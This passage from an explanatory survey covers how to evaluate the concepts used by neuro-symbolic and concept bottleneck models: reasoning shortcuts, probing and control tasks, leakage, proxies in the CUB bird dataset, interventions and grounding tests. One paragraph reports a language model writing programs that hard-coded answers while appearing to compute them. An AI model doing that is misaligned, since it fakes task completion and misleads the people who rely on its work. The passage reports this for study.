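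A single annotated frame with a lone pedestrian would be enough to distinguish these two solutions. BEARS tested using uncertainty to choose what to annotate in an experiment with coloured shapes. The researchers first annotated ten red squares and then, in each round, the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy. Concept accuracy rose above 90% only when they used the entropy of a five-member bears ensemble. Using the entropy of an ordinary DeepProbLog model was no better than choosing objects at random, because that model was confident about objects it misread and so had low entropy on them.

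Using uncertainty to choose which examples to annotate may be unnecessary if the annotator can get one example of every concept value, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototype results on a similar puzzle suggest. Uncertainty is more useful when there are too many concepts to annotate an example of each.

A shortcut that all members of the ensemble share produces no disagreement, so this method will not select the inputs it affects. Annotating some random inputs as well is sensible because they can expose such a shortcut.

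## Concepts without names: matching, probing and learned rules

To compare predictions with annotations, an evaluator has to know which output stands for which concept. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the rules name each concept. A concept bottleneck model trained only on labels doesn't name its outputs. For the dashcam frames, it might have two outputs, slot 1 and slot 2, and learn its own rule for turning them into "stop" or "go". If slot 1 responds to pedestrians and slot 2 to red lights, the model has learned the intended concepts, but the evaluator still has to find out which slot represents which concept.

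### Matching slots to annotations

The usual method is to try every way of naming the slots and keep the best one:

1. On a set of annotated inputs, compute the correlation between each annotated concept and each slot.
2. Find the one-to-one assignment of slots to concepts with the highest total correlation.
3. Name the slots accordingly and compute the concept scores.

With 21 concepts there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

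In the running example, the swapped solution's "red light" output has a correlation of −0.09 with real red lights and 1 with pedestrians. Matching therefore exchanges the two names, and every concept score becomes perfect. The merged solution's only active output has a correlation of 0.67 with red lights and 0.53 with pedestrians. Matching keeps its name, "red light", so the scores don't change.

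Matching can fail even when an extractor keeps all the information about the concepts. For example, an extractor's first slot might respond to red lights, and its second might respond when exactly one of the two objects, a red light or a pedestrian, is present. All four combinations of concepts get different outputs, so no information is lost. The rule "stop if either slot is active" also gives the right labels, even though neither slot stands for pedestrians.

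| Extractor | Red light, before matching | Pedestrian, before matching | Red light, after matching | Pedestrian, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped solution | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Merged solution | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Second slot means "exactly one object" | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

An evaluator could decode the last extractor by matching whole combinations of concepts instead of single ones. The mapping needs only four entries here, but this approach is impractical for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA.

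A slot can also be inverted, so that it is active when there is no pedestrian. Its correlation with pedestrians is then −1, and an evaluator who looks only for high positive values will miss it. In their 2025 study of learned inference layers, Bortolotti and colleagues avoid this by matching the values of a concept. For example, if a digit reader uses its code 7 for every image of a 2, matching translates that code to 2.

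Matching is a mistake when the concepts' names matter. An ambulance with the swapped solution still drives past pedestrians under the emergency rule, even if its matched score is good. For a predictor with fixed, named rules, the evaluator should report the unmatched score, and can add the matched one to show whether renaming the concepts would fix the model.

### Right concepts with a wrong rule

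A model that also learns its rule from data can predict every concept correctly and still learn the wrong rule. On the quiet road from the earlier example, no frame shows both a pedestrian and a red light. A bottleneck model could identify the objects in every frame correctly and learn the rule "stop if exactly one object is present". Its concept accuracy and label accuracy would both be 100% on these frames, but it would drive on when a pedestrian crosses at a red light.

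The concepts and the rule can also both be wrong and still produce correct labels together. Bortolotti and colleagues call any optimal pair of extractor and rule a *joint reasoning shortcut* unless it is the intended pair up to renaming. Their main example is the parity task, where a model decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs never put an even digit before an odd one. A model can again reduce each digit to its remainder after division by 2, and then subtract the second remainder from the first.

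| Digits | Reduced to | Correct label (1 = odd sum) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

The extractor has merged ten digits into two values, and subtraction is the wrong operation, yet every training label is right.

Learning the rule makes many more shortcuts possible. With the stopping rule fixed, 27 remappings fit the labels of the dashcam frames. If the model can also choose any of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no concepts, 216 pairs of remapping and rule fit. Eight of these are the intended solution under other names, since the two slots can come in either order and each can be inverted. The other 208 are joint shortcuts. For the parity task with digits up to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000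 when it is learned. A direct count for one network that reads each digit separately gives 179 and about 58 million. The figures depend on what each count assumes, but the increase is more than a thousandfold in both.

### When labels identify both parts

The definition of success has to allow for renaming. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, a model has the *intended semantics* if two conditions hold:

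- Each slot corresponds to exactly one true concept, through a translation that can be reversed.
- The learned rule gives the same label as the true rule once the translation has been undone.

A dashcam model with the slots "no red light" and "no pedestrian" and the rule "stop unless both are active" meets both conditions.

Their identification theorem extends the guarantee for fixed rules and keeps its assumptions, including extremality. If the task has no joint shortcuts in which extractor and rule are both certain, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. The number of such shortcuts is

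N = Σ 1[β(α(c)) = β\*(c) for every c in the support] − (pairs with the intended semantics)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a remapping α and a rule β, and β\* is the true rule.

Ordinary digit addition passes this test if one network reads both images and every pair of digits occurs in the training data. If the network gave two different digits a and b the same code, it would give the pairs (a, a) and (a, b) the same label, although their sums, 2a and a + b, are different. Each digit must therefore have its own code, and because the training data contain all 100 pairs, they determine the rule for every pair of codes.

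The argument fails for parity, where a 0 and a 2 can share a code.

### Scoring the learned rule

To check a learned rule, the evaluator has to run it on correct concepts expressed in the model's own codes. Bortolotti and colleagues translated the annotated concepts into these codes using the assignment found by matching, fed them to the learned inference layer and computed the F1 of the resulting labels. They could test all 100 combinations of two digits, but drew a random sample for larger tasks.

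Six kinds of model were trained on labels alone, with five random seeds each. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, and the others had to learn it. Deep Symbolic Learning stores its rule as a table with one entry for each pair of codes and reasons with fuzzy logic. One variant replaces the fuzzy logic with probabilistic logic, and another adds a bears ensemble of extractors. The self-explaining network uses a second neural network to weight its concepts and must also reconstruct the image from them. All scores in the table are F1 scores, and the concept scores were computed after matching.

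| Model | Addition: label | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Parity: label | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
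| with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| with probabilistic logic and bears | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

On addition, two of the models recovered both the digits and the rule almost perfectly without any annotated digits, as the theorem predicts, but none of the models did so on parity.

Deep Symbolic Learning's parity scores are almost exactly what the odd-even reduction would produce. Its collapse was 0.80, so it used two of the ten codes. If one code covers the five even digits and the other the five odd ones, matching can name each code after only one digit. Those two digits get an F1 of 0.33 each and the other eight get 0, for an average of 0.07. This model would also use only 4 of the 100 entries in its rule table. Training doesn't affect the other 96, so about half of them should be right by chance, for an accuracy of about 52%. The rule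 score of 0.52 therefore reflects a rule that works for two codes and was never learned for the rest.

Any mistake in the matching also affects the rule score. When a model merges digits, the unused codes have no correct partner, and the assignment pairs them arbitrarily with the remaining digits. The evaluator may then test a good rule on scrambled input.

This may have affected a second experiment, in which Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the parity task but left out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. They added digit annotations, trained the rule directly on correct digits, or did both.

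| Digits annotated | Rule trained on correct digits | Familiar pairs: label F1 | Familiar pairs: rule F1 | New pairs: label F1 | New pairs: rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The third row is the strongest evidence that checking concepts is not enough. The model had annotations for every digit but still got most of the new pairs wrong, because its training didn't show what the rule should do with them. In the second row, the rule was trained on correct digits but scored only 0.56, which may be because of the matching.

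The 0.69 in the last row, with a standard deviation of 0.27, may also be too low. All 25 new pairs have the label "odd". If the rule answers "even" for one of them, a macro average includes a second class with an F1 of 0 and drops to about 0.49.

Results on more complicated images were no better. In one task, the bottleneck model classified rendered scenes of simple objects from the CLEVR dataset, for instance by whether a scene contained both a large cube and a large cylinder. Its F1 was 0.99 on labels, 0.19 on concepts and 0.01 on the rule. Random guessing among three classes should score above 0.01, so either the rule or the matching must have been systematically off. On BDD-OIA, the model's F1 was 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on the rule.

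Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the standard remedies on the parity and CLEVR tasks. Annotating concepts improved every score. Neither the concepts nor the rule improved when the model was rewarded for reconstructing the image, for using all codes equally, or for giving altered copies of an image the same concepts (contrastive learning). Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, which can still be useful because Marconato and colleagues recommend preventing collapse first and renaming the concepts afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues leave open whether stronger remedies exist for joint shortcuts.

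### Reading concepts from a network's activity

Many networks have no concept layer at all. A plain network that maps a dashcam frame directly to "stop" or "go" may still represent pedestrians somewhere in its *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce for each input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to find them. The evaluator leaves the network unchanged, records its activations for annotated frames with and without pedestrians, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. A linear probe predicts a pedestrian if

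v · z + b > 0

where z is the list of activations, v a list of weights and b a constant. The direction v is known as a *concept activation vector*.

A probe that finds pedestrians in 95% of new frames shows that the network's activations contain information about pedestrians, but the frames themselves contain it too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In that case the probe has learned to recognise pedestrians, even if the network has not.

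The network may also represent a concept without using it. Suppose an early layer distinguishes people from lights and a later layer combines both into "something to stop for". A probe on the early layer would detect pedestrians very accurately, even though the network behaves like the merged solution.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself rather than from the model it reads. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model that represents a word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb without detecting anything about the word's role in the sentence.

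A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
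|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes tag parts of speech equally well, but the large one can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes a word's identity easier to read.

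Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by repeating a control task on a network with random weights, where accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods. So low selectivity can mean that the network preserves word identity well, rather than that the probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is too easy. A lookup table that stores each word's tag from the training set and guesses the most common tag for unknown words solves it almost completely, without learning any weights.

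Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents them as one. They need some adjustment for photographs, because photographs don't repeat the way words do. For the dashcam, the evaluator could give each street a random tag. If a probe can predict these tags in new frames, it can recognise streets, so it might be finding pedestrians by recognising the streets where people usually cross.

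### Probes trained without the concept

High selectivity doesn't show that a probe has learned the concept rather than something correlated with it. A probe meant to detect pedestrians can be highly selective even if it detects zebra crossings instead, because it doesn't need to memorise anything to do so.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far such correlations can carry a probe. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, dogs and buildings. For each one they trained two probes:

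1. The first was an ordinary probe, trained on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. They ran it on further images without a horse and collected 50 in which it wrongly detected one.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without a horse.

The second probe was trained without any examples of horses. The ordinary probes averaged 81% on 100 images with the object and 100 without, and the probes trained on false alarms averaged 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes trained without the concept achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

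The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The experiment shows that 74% accuracy is possible without the concept, so an evaluator needs a stricter standard than beating 50%. It does not prove that three quarters of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlations. A false alarm for "horse" may show an animal with a horse's legs and coat, and detecting those features is part of detecting a horse. Some false alarms may also contain a horse that the annotators missed.

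Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest also testing whether a probe responds to the part of the image that contains the object, and whether its answer stays the same when the image is altered. Probes that ignore an object's position and probes that take its location into account both did better on these tests. For the dashcam, a stricter annotated test set would include empty crossings and pedestrians away from crossings.

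*Sparse autoencoders* are networks used to look for concepts without annotations. They are trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large collection. The features have no names, so the evaluator must again match them to annotated concepts, now with thousands of candidates for each concept. The best candidate can score well by chance. With 20 annotated images, half of them showing a pedestrian, a feature that fires at random has a 0.6% chance of agreeing with at least 16 annotations. Among 10,000 such features, about 59 would reach 80% accuracy. The evaluator should therefore choose the feature on one set of images and score it on another.

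### Symbols written out by language models

Language models can write their intermediate concepts in plain words. For example, a user can ask a model that reads images to list the objects in a scene, then let an ordinary program compute the answer from the list. The listed concepts already have names, so nobody has to match them. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), who call these concepts symbols, compared this approach with Scallop, a system that trains a neural network together with a fixed program, in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*.

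One test of Scallop used only problems that it answered correctly and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered wrongly. On CLUTRR, which asks how people in a short story are related, none of Scallop's selected answers rested on the correct symbols. The share was 14% on CLEVR and, based on human judgements, 16% on a task of identifying plants from leaves. People judged 59% of Scallop's descriptions of leaf edges, 60% of its descriptions of leaf shapes and 47% of its descriptions of leaf textures to be wrong, but they agreed with each other about texture hardly more often than expected by chance.

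Stein and colleagues call this *symbol hallucination*. In one case, Scallop invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led the program to the correct relationship. The language model had extracted the right facts, but the program could not derive an answer from them.

The percentages cover only the selected problems, so they don't show how often Scallop's symbols are wrong overall, but they do explain where its advantage came from. The best of the trained systems beat the best of the prompted ones by 31 percentage points on the leaf task. When people examined cases behind that lead, they found wrong symbols in most of them.

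Marconato and colleagues cite related work by the same group as evidence of symbol hallucination in language models. In this comparison, though, the trained system, Scallop, produced the wrong symbols behind right answers, often for a reason similar to the cause of a reasoning shortcut. Scallop learned from final answers, and its program accepted more than one set of symbols for an answer.

Symbol hallucination is a broader term than reasoning shortcut because it also covers cases where the program is wrong. The driving rules in the earlier example leave out cyclists, so a model has to report a cyclist as a pedestrian or a red light to get "stop" right. In a reasoning shortcut, the true concepts would also have given the right label.

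Prompting alone, as in the earlier tests of Qwen2.5-VL, does not favour wrong symbols that preserve the answer, and a prompted model's mistakes often change it. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave six reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours. The models invented connections that the prompt didn't contain, which appeared to explain a significant share of every model's wrong answers and the vast majority for some. In such cases, checking the answers is enough to reveal that something went wrong.

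When a language model also writes the program, the rule needs checking too. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to solve problems by writing code. On tasks suited to computation, more than half of the programs hard-coded the answer. One program was supposed to count objects in two regions of an image. It worked through the problem in its comments, set the counts to 2 and 1, and returned 3, but the correct answer was 1.

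Such a program has named variables and runs without errors, but it contains no rule to test on other inputs. Stein and colleagues developed a method that first has the model write the relevant facts as structured data, then rejects programs with faults such as a fixed answer. It reduced the share of faulty programs by 65% on these tasks. The method can send doubtful facts back for revision, but it has no annotations to compare them with, so an evaluator still has to check separately whether the listed objects are in the image.

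## How a model can pass a concept check and still not use the concept

Comparing concept predictions with annotations exposes a reasoning shortcut because the shortcut's concepts are wrong. But a concept bottleneck model can agree with nearly every annotation and still base its labels on something other than those concepts. In *leakage*, a concept's score carries information about the label beyond the concept's meaning. With a *proxy*, the model detects something that usually accompanies the concept, such as a bird's species instead of its wing colour.

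### Leakage in a single score

Suppose a bottleneck model has a single concept, "a pedestrian is present". In one frame, a pedestrian is on the pavement and the driver keeps going. In another, a pedestrian is on the road and the driver stops. The extractor scores the concept 0.7 in the first frame and 0.9 in the second. Both scores are above 0.5, so both correctly count as "present". If the inference layer predicts "stop" only for scores above 0.8, both of its labels are correct too. The pedestrian's position decides the label, and the model has encoded that position in the difference between 0.7 and 0.9.

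Suppose the model scores 100 frames, giving 0.1 to the 40 without a pedestrian, 0.7 to the 30 with one on the pavement and 0.9 to the 30 with one on the road. Concept accuracy and label accuracy are both 100%. Yet someone who knew only whether each frame contained a pedestrian could get at most 70 labels right. Someone inspecting the model would probably take the 0.7 for lower confidence and not realise it means "on the pavement".

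*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that such scores can give the inference layer information about other concepts or the label. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It rewards each component for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole image. The paper proposes a penalty that pulls each component towards a value that depends only on the concept, which would be the same for both pedestrian frames.

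A simpler remedy is a *hard* bottleneck model, which rounds every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the inference layer. A *soft* model passes on the unrounded scores. Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty, such as when a pedestrian is half hidden. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, notes that hard models often have lower label accuracy as a result.

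### Species instead of wings

Rounding concept predictions to yes or no doesn't stop a model from using proxies. In the usual version of the CUB bird dataset, Koh and colleagues replaced each image's annotations with a majority vote for its species. All images of a species therefore have the same annotations, even if a bird's legs are outside the picture. A model that recognises the species could look up all 112 concepts in a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining the bird's wings or beak. A hard bottleneck wouldn't prevent this, because the yes-or-no answers would still identify the species.

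Saralajew and colleagues cite examples from 2021 in which a model's concepts for wing pattern or leg colour responded to the whole bird. A proxy like this also makes corrections unreliable. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the inference layer learns to use it as evidence of the species, so a user who looks at the beak and corrects the score changes something other than what they intended.

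### The audit of the bird dataset

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of how bottleneck models achieve their label accuracy on CUB. They tested ordinary bottleneck models and *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept with a visible score and a list of numbers.

A first test measured how well models could identify species from the concepts alone. Classifiers that received only each image's annotations identified the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The 37.5% is a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because a single crowd worker annotated each image and the annotations contain mistakes.

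The audit also scored models on annotations they had not trained on. The table shows concept accuracy for the ordinary bottleneck model.

| Trained on | Scored on species-level annotations | Scored on image-level annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Species-level annotations | 0.946 | 0.811 |
| Image-level annotations | 0.841 | 0.800 |

The two sets of annotations agree only about 82% of the time, so even a perfect copy of one would score about 0.82 on the other. The fall from 0.946 to 0.811 therefore does not by itself show that the model got worse at detecting the birds' attributes. Saralajew and colleagues read these cross-comparisons as a sign that both sets describe the same attributes. They find the 0.946 more revealing, because to reach it a model has to predict concepts typical of the species but not visible in the image.

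Image-level training does not fully solve the problem either. Its average area under the ROC curve was only 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, despite the 0.800 in the second row.

Next, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the species from a model's concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's own.

| Model and training annotations | Model's own label accuracy | From concept scores | From rounded scores |
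|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

A gap between the first two columns suggests that the label depends on information outside the visible scores. For the embedding model with image-level training, this gap is 15 points, and a classifier that read the internal lists of numbers closed it. A gap between the last two columns suggests that the exact size of the scores, such as 0.7 rather than 0.9, carries information. With species-level training, this gap is below one point, so the rounded answers identify nearly as many species as the exact scores do, as expected if the answers are a proxy for the species.

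To find out where the species information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could draw on.

| Visible area for each score | Concept accuracy | Species identified from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

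Moving to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by only 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the patch that best shows the concept. When the researchers also trained the 33-pixel model on the species labels, species accuracy rose to 55% and concept accuracy fell to 71%. They caution that changing the network may alter more than the visible area, and very small patches miss legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing. The audit covers one dataset and does not test what happens when a user corrects a concept.

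### Replacing predictions with true concepts

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with its true value. To test a model this way, the evaluator replaces more and more predictions on annotated inputs and records the label accuracy. In the 100 pedestrian frames, all 60 frames with a pedestrian get the value 1, so the model stops in all of them. Label accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, although every yes-or-no answer was already correct.

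Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, regard such a fall as a reliable sign of leakage. They measure it with an intervention score:

intervention score = accuracy of an inference layer trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model after replacing every concept

They compared pairs of models with nearly the same concept accuracy, on a table of numbers and two sets of simple rendered images.

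| Dataset | Concept accuracy of the two models | Intervention score of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.00 and 0.30 |
| dSprites | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.00 and 0.14 |
| 3dshapes | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.00 and 0.67 |

In the last pair, both models predicted every concept correctly, but one lost two thirds of its label accuracy when it received those concepts as plain zeros and ones.

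The score can miss leakage that makes up for a missing concept. In the pedestrian example, the score is 0 because an inference layer trained on the true concept also gets only 70 labels right. The accuracy before the interventions is therefore worth reporting too.

Accuracy that rises after interventions doesn't rule out leakage either. A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects the list that matches the truth. Training usually includes some of these interventions, so the model can learn to put more information about the label into the matching list. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on two of five datasets. On CUB, interventions can also raise accuracy because the species-level annotations identify the species. Replacing every predicted concept with its annotation practically gives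 the inference layer the answer, even if the extractor relied on proxies.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a related test, which connects the extractor of one model to the inference layer of another. If the first model uses a private code such as 0.7 and 0.9, the second model's inference layer is unlikely to share it. On CUB, these swaps lowered label accuracy by less than one point. On a synthetic task with weak concept supervision, the original models labelled almost everything correctly, but the swapped combinations did no better than chance. Concept accuracy had also fallen to chance on that task, so comparing the concepts with annotations would have revealed the problem. The CUB result doesn't rule out proxies, because models trained on the same annotations can all learn the same proxies.

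### Benchmarks with known concepts

When an intervention fails on real data, it is hard to tell whether the model, the annotations or the choice of concepts is responsible. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built benchmarks from computer-generated images. In one, a model classifies cartoon robots as Glorps or Drents by body features such as head shape. The researchers know every robot's features and the rule that determines its type.

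The table shows the label accuracy of bottleneck models trained on five sets of concepts, before and after all uncertain concepts were replaced with their true values. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

| Concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from the training sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with annotations made by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
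| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

In the last three rows, true information made the model less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues gave the models their own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding didn't change which concepts were marked present or absent, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have relied on the exact scores. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

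This test requires no concept annotations, so it is an easy first check for leakage. However, part of a drop in performance may come from losing legitimate uncertainty, and the test won't detect a proxy whose rounded answers already contain all the information the inference layer needs.

In the second row, the problem is instead an incomplete concept list. The robots have ten foot shapes, but the list covered only the six that appeared in the training sample. For a robot with one of the four missing shapes, every foot concept is false, so correcting the concepts can't indicate whether its feet are flat or pointed. Even with all listed concepts corrected, the bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

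The results also depend on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, while the language model's produced only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about the robots' knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

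In another benchmark, models judge whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts for its rows, columns and blocks. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with at least one concept predicted wrongly rose from a quarter to more than half. With a target accuracy of 99%, the share of boards that a bottleneck model could decide without help fell from 80% to 59%.

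### Measuring the extra information

Other tests measure how much information a concept's representation contains beyond the concept itself. Espinosa Zarlenga and other researchers proposed one, the *oracle impurity score*, in 2023. For every pair of concepts, the evaluator trains a small network to predict the true value of the second concept from the model's representation of the first. Concepts are often correlated, so some success is normal. The score therefore compares these predictions with predictions made from the first concept's true value.

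Parisini and colleagues found that this measure was well above zero for hard models, which should have no leakage, and that it varied widely when they computed it repeatedly for the same model. It also measures only information about other concepts, so it can miss information about the label.

Their own measure uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a single concept, the *concepts-task leakage* score is

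CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted score, c the true concept, y the label, I the mutual information and H the entropy. In the pedestrian example, the true concept removes 32% of the uncertainty about the label and the predicted score removes all of it, so CTL is 0.68. A second score, for *interconcept leakage*, compares the mutual information between two predicted concepts with that between the true ones.

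Both scores were close to zero for hard models. Across eight dataset settings, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always higher than the oracle impurity score's. The evidence for the interconcept score is weaker, because in three of the eight settings it had a slightly lower correlation than the older measure it was meant to improve on.

A positive CTL can also come from an ordinary reasoning shortcut. Without label noise, the average CTL over the two concepts is 0.07 for the swapped solution and 0.28 for the merged one, because the merged solution's "red light" is the same as the label. A model that looks up CUB's species-level annotations in a table has a CTL of 0, since its predictions equal the annotations. CTL should therefore be reported alongside concept accuracy, though neither metric detects a perfect proxy such as this lookup.

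To test a leakage measure, researchers need data with a known amount of leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes synthetic labels that depend on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term. The experimenter sets how many input features the concepts cover and how much of the remaining information enters the leakage term.

Parisini and colleagues also used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage increased when training gave little weight to the concepts and when the concept representation could hold more than a yes or no. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the label depends on, and in 7 of 9 when the inference layer was too simple for the true rule. In one example, which uses the same "or" rule as the dashcam frames, training gave the concepts very little weight, and the model's scores for the first concept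 followed the label more closely than the concept itself.

### Checking where the evidence is

For concepts that belong to a particular place in an image, an evaluator can check whether the model responds to that place. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, use a measure called the Concept Trustworthiness Score:

1. Compute a map of how strongly each part of the image supports the concept.
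2. Place a window of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, around the map's highest point.
3. Count a hit if the window touches the region that people annotated for the concept.

The same network was trained with and without the annotated regions. The table also gives mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank images with a concept above images without it.

| Dataset | Precision, with regions | Precision, without | Hits, with regions | Hits, without |
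|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 88.5% | 88.2% | 83.6% | 39.9% |
| Objects and animals (Pascal-Part) | 90.1% | 90.1% | 89.7% | 35.6% |
| Monuments (MonuMAI) | 81.5% | 79.0% | 91.3% | 49.2% |
| Synthetic birds (FunnyBirds) | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 33.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 98.4% | 17.8% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 73.2% | 73.4% | 99.9% | 64.8% |

A network trained on the regions predictably does well when tested on them. More importantly, the version without this training predicted the concepts about equally well, so its precision didn't reveal that its evidence was usually in the wrong place. The test is also lenient, since its window accepts peaks near the region.

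The CUB audit used a stricter test on its model with 33-pixel patches. The distance between a concept's strongest response and the right body part had to be within 15% of the diagonal of a box around the bird.

| Body part | Trained on species-level annotations | Trained on image-level annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
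| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

This test included only visible parts and concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, so every miss was a correct prediction whose peak fell outside the relevant part. With species-level annotations, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, presumably because the head is a good indicator of species.

The location of the peak is still indirect evidence, because in most networks the features at one point can include information from the rest of the image. A more direct test is to blur the relevant part and see whether the concept score falls. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, its scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so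 that part clearly affected the label even though the concept scores barely changed.

Both kinds of test require annotated regions and don't work for concepts such as overall size or shape, which have no single location.

### When leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage. Most concept sets are incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete set cannot be accurate. In the pedestrian example, a leak-free model can get at most 70 labels right.

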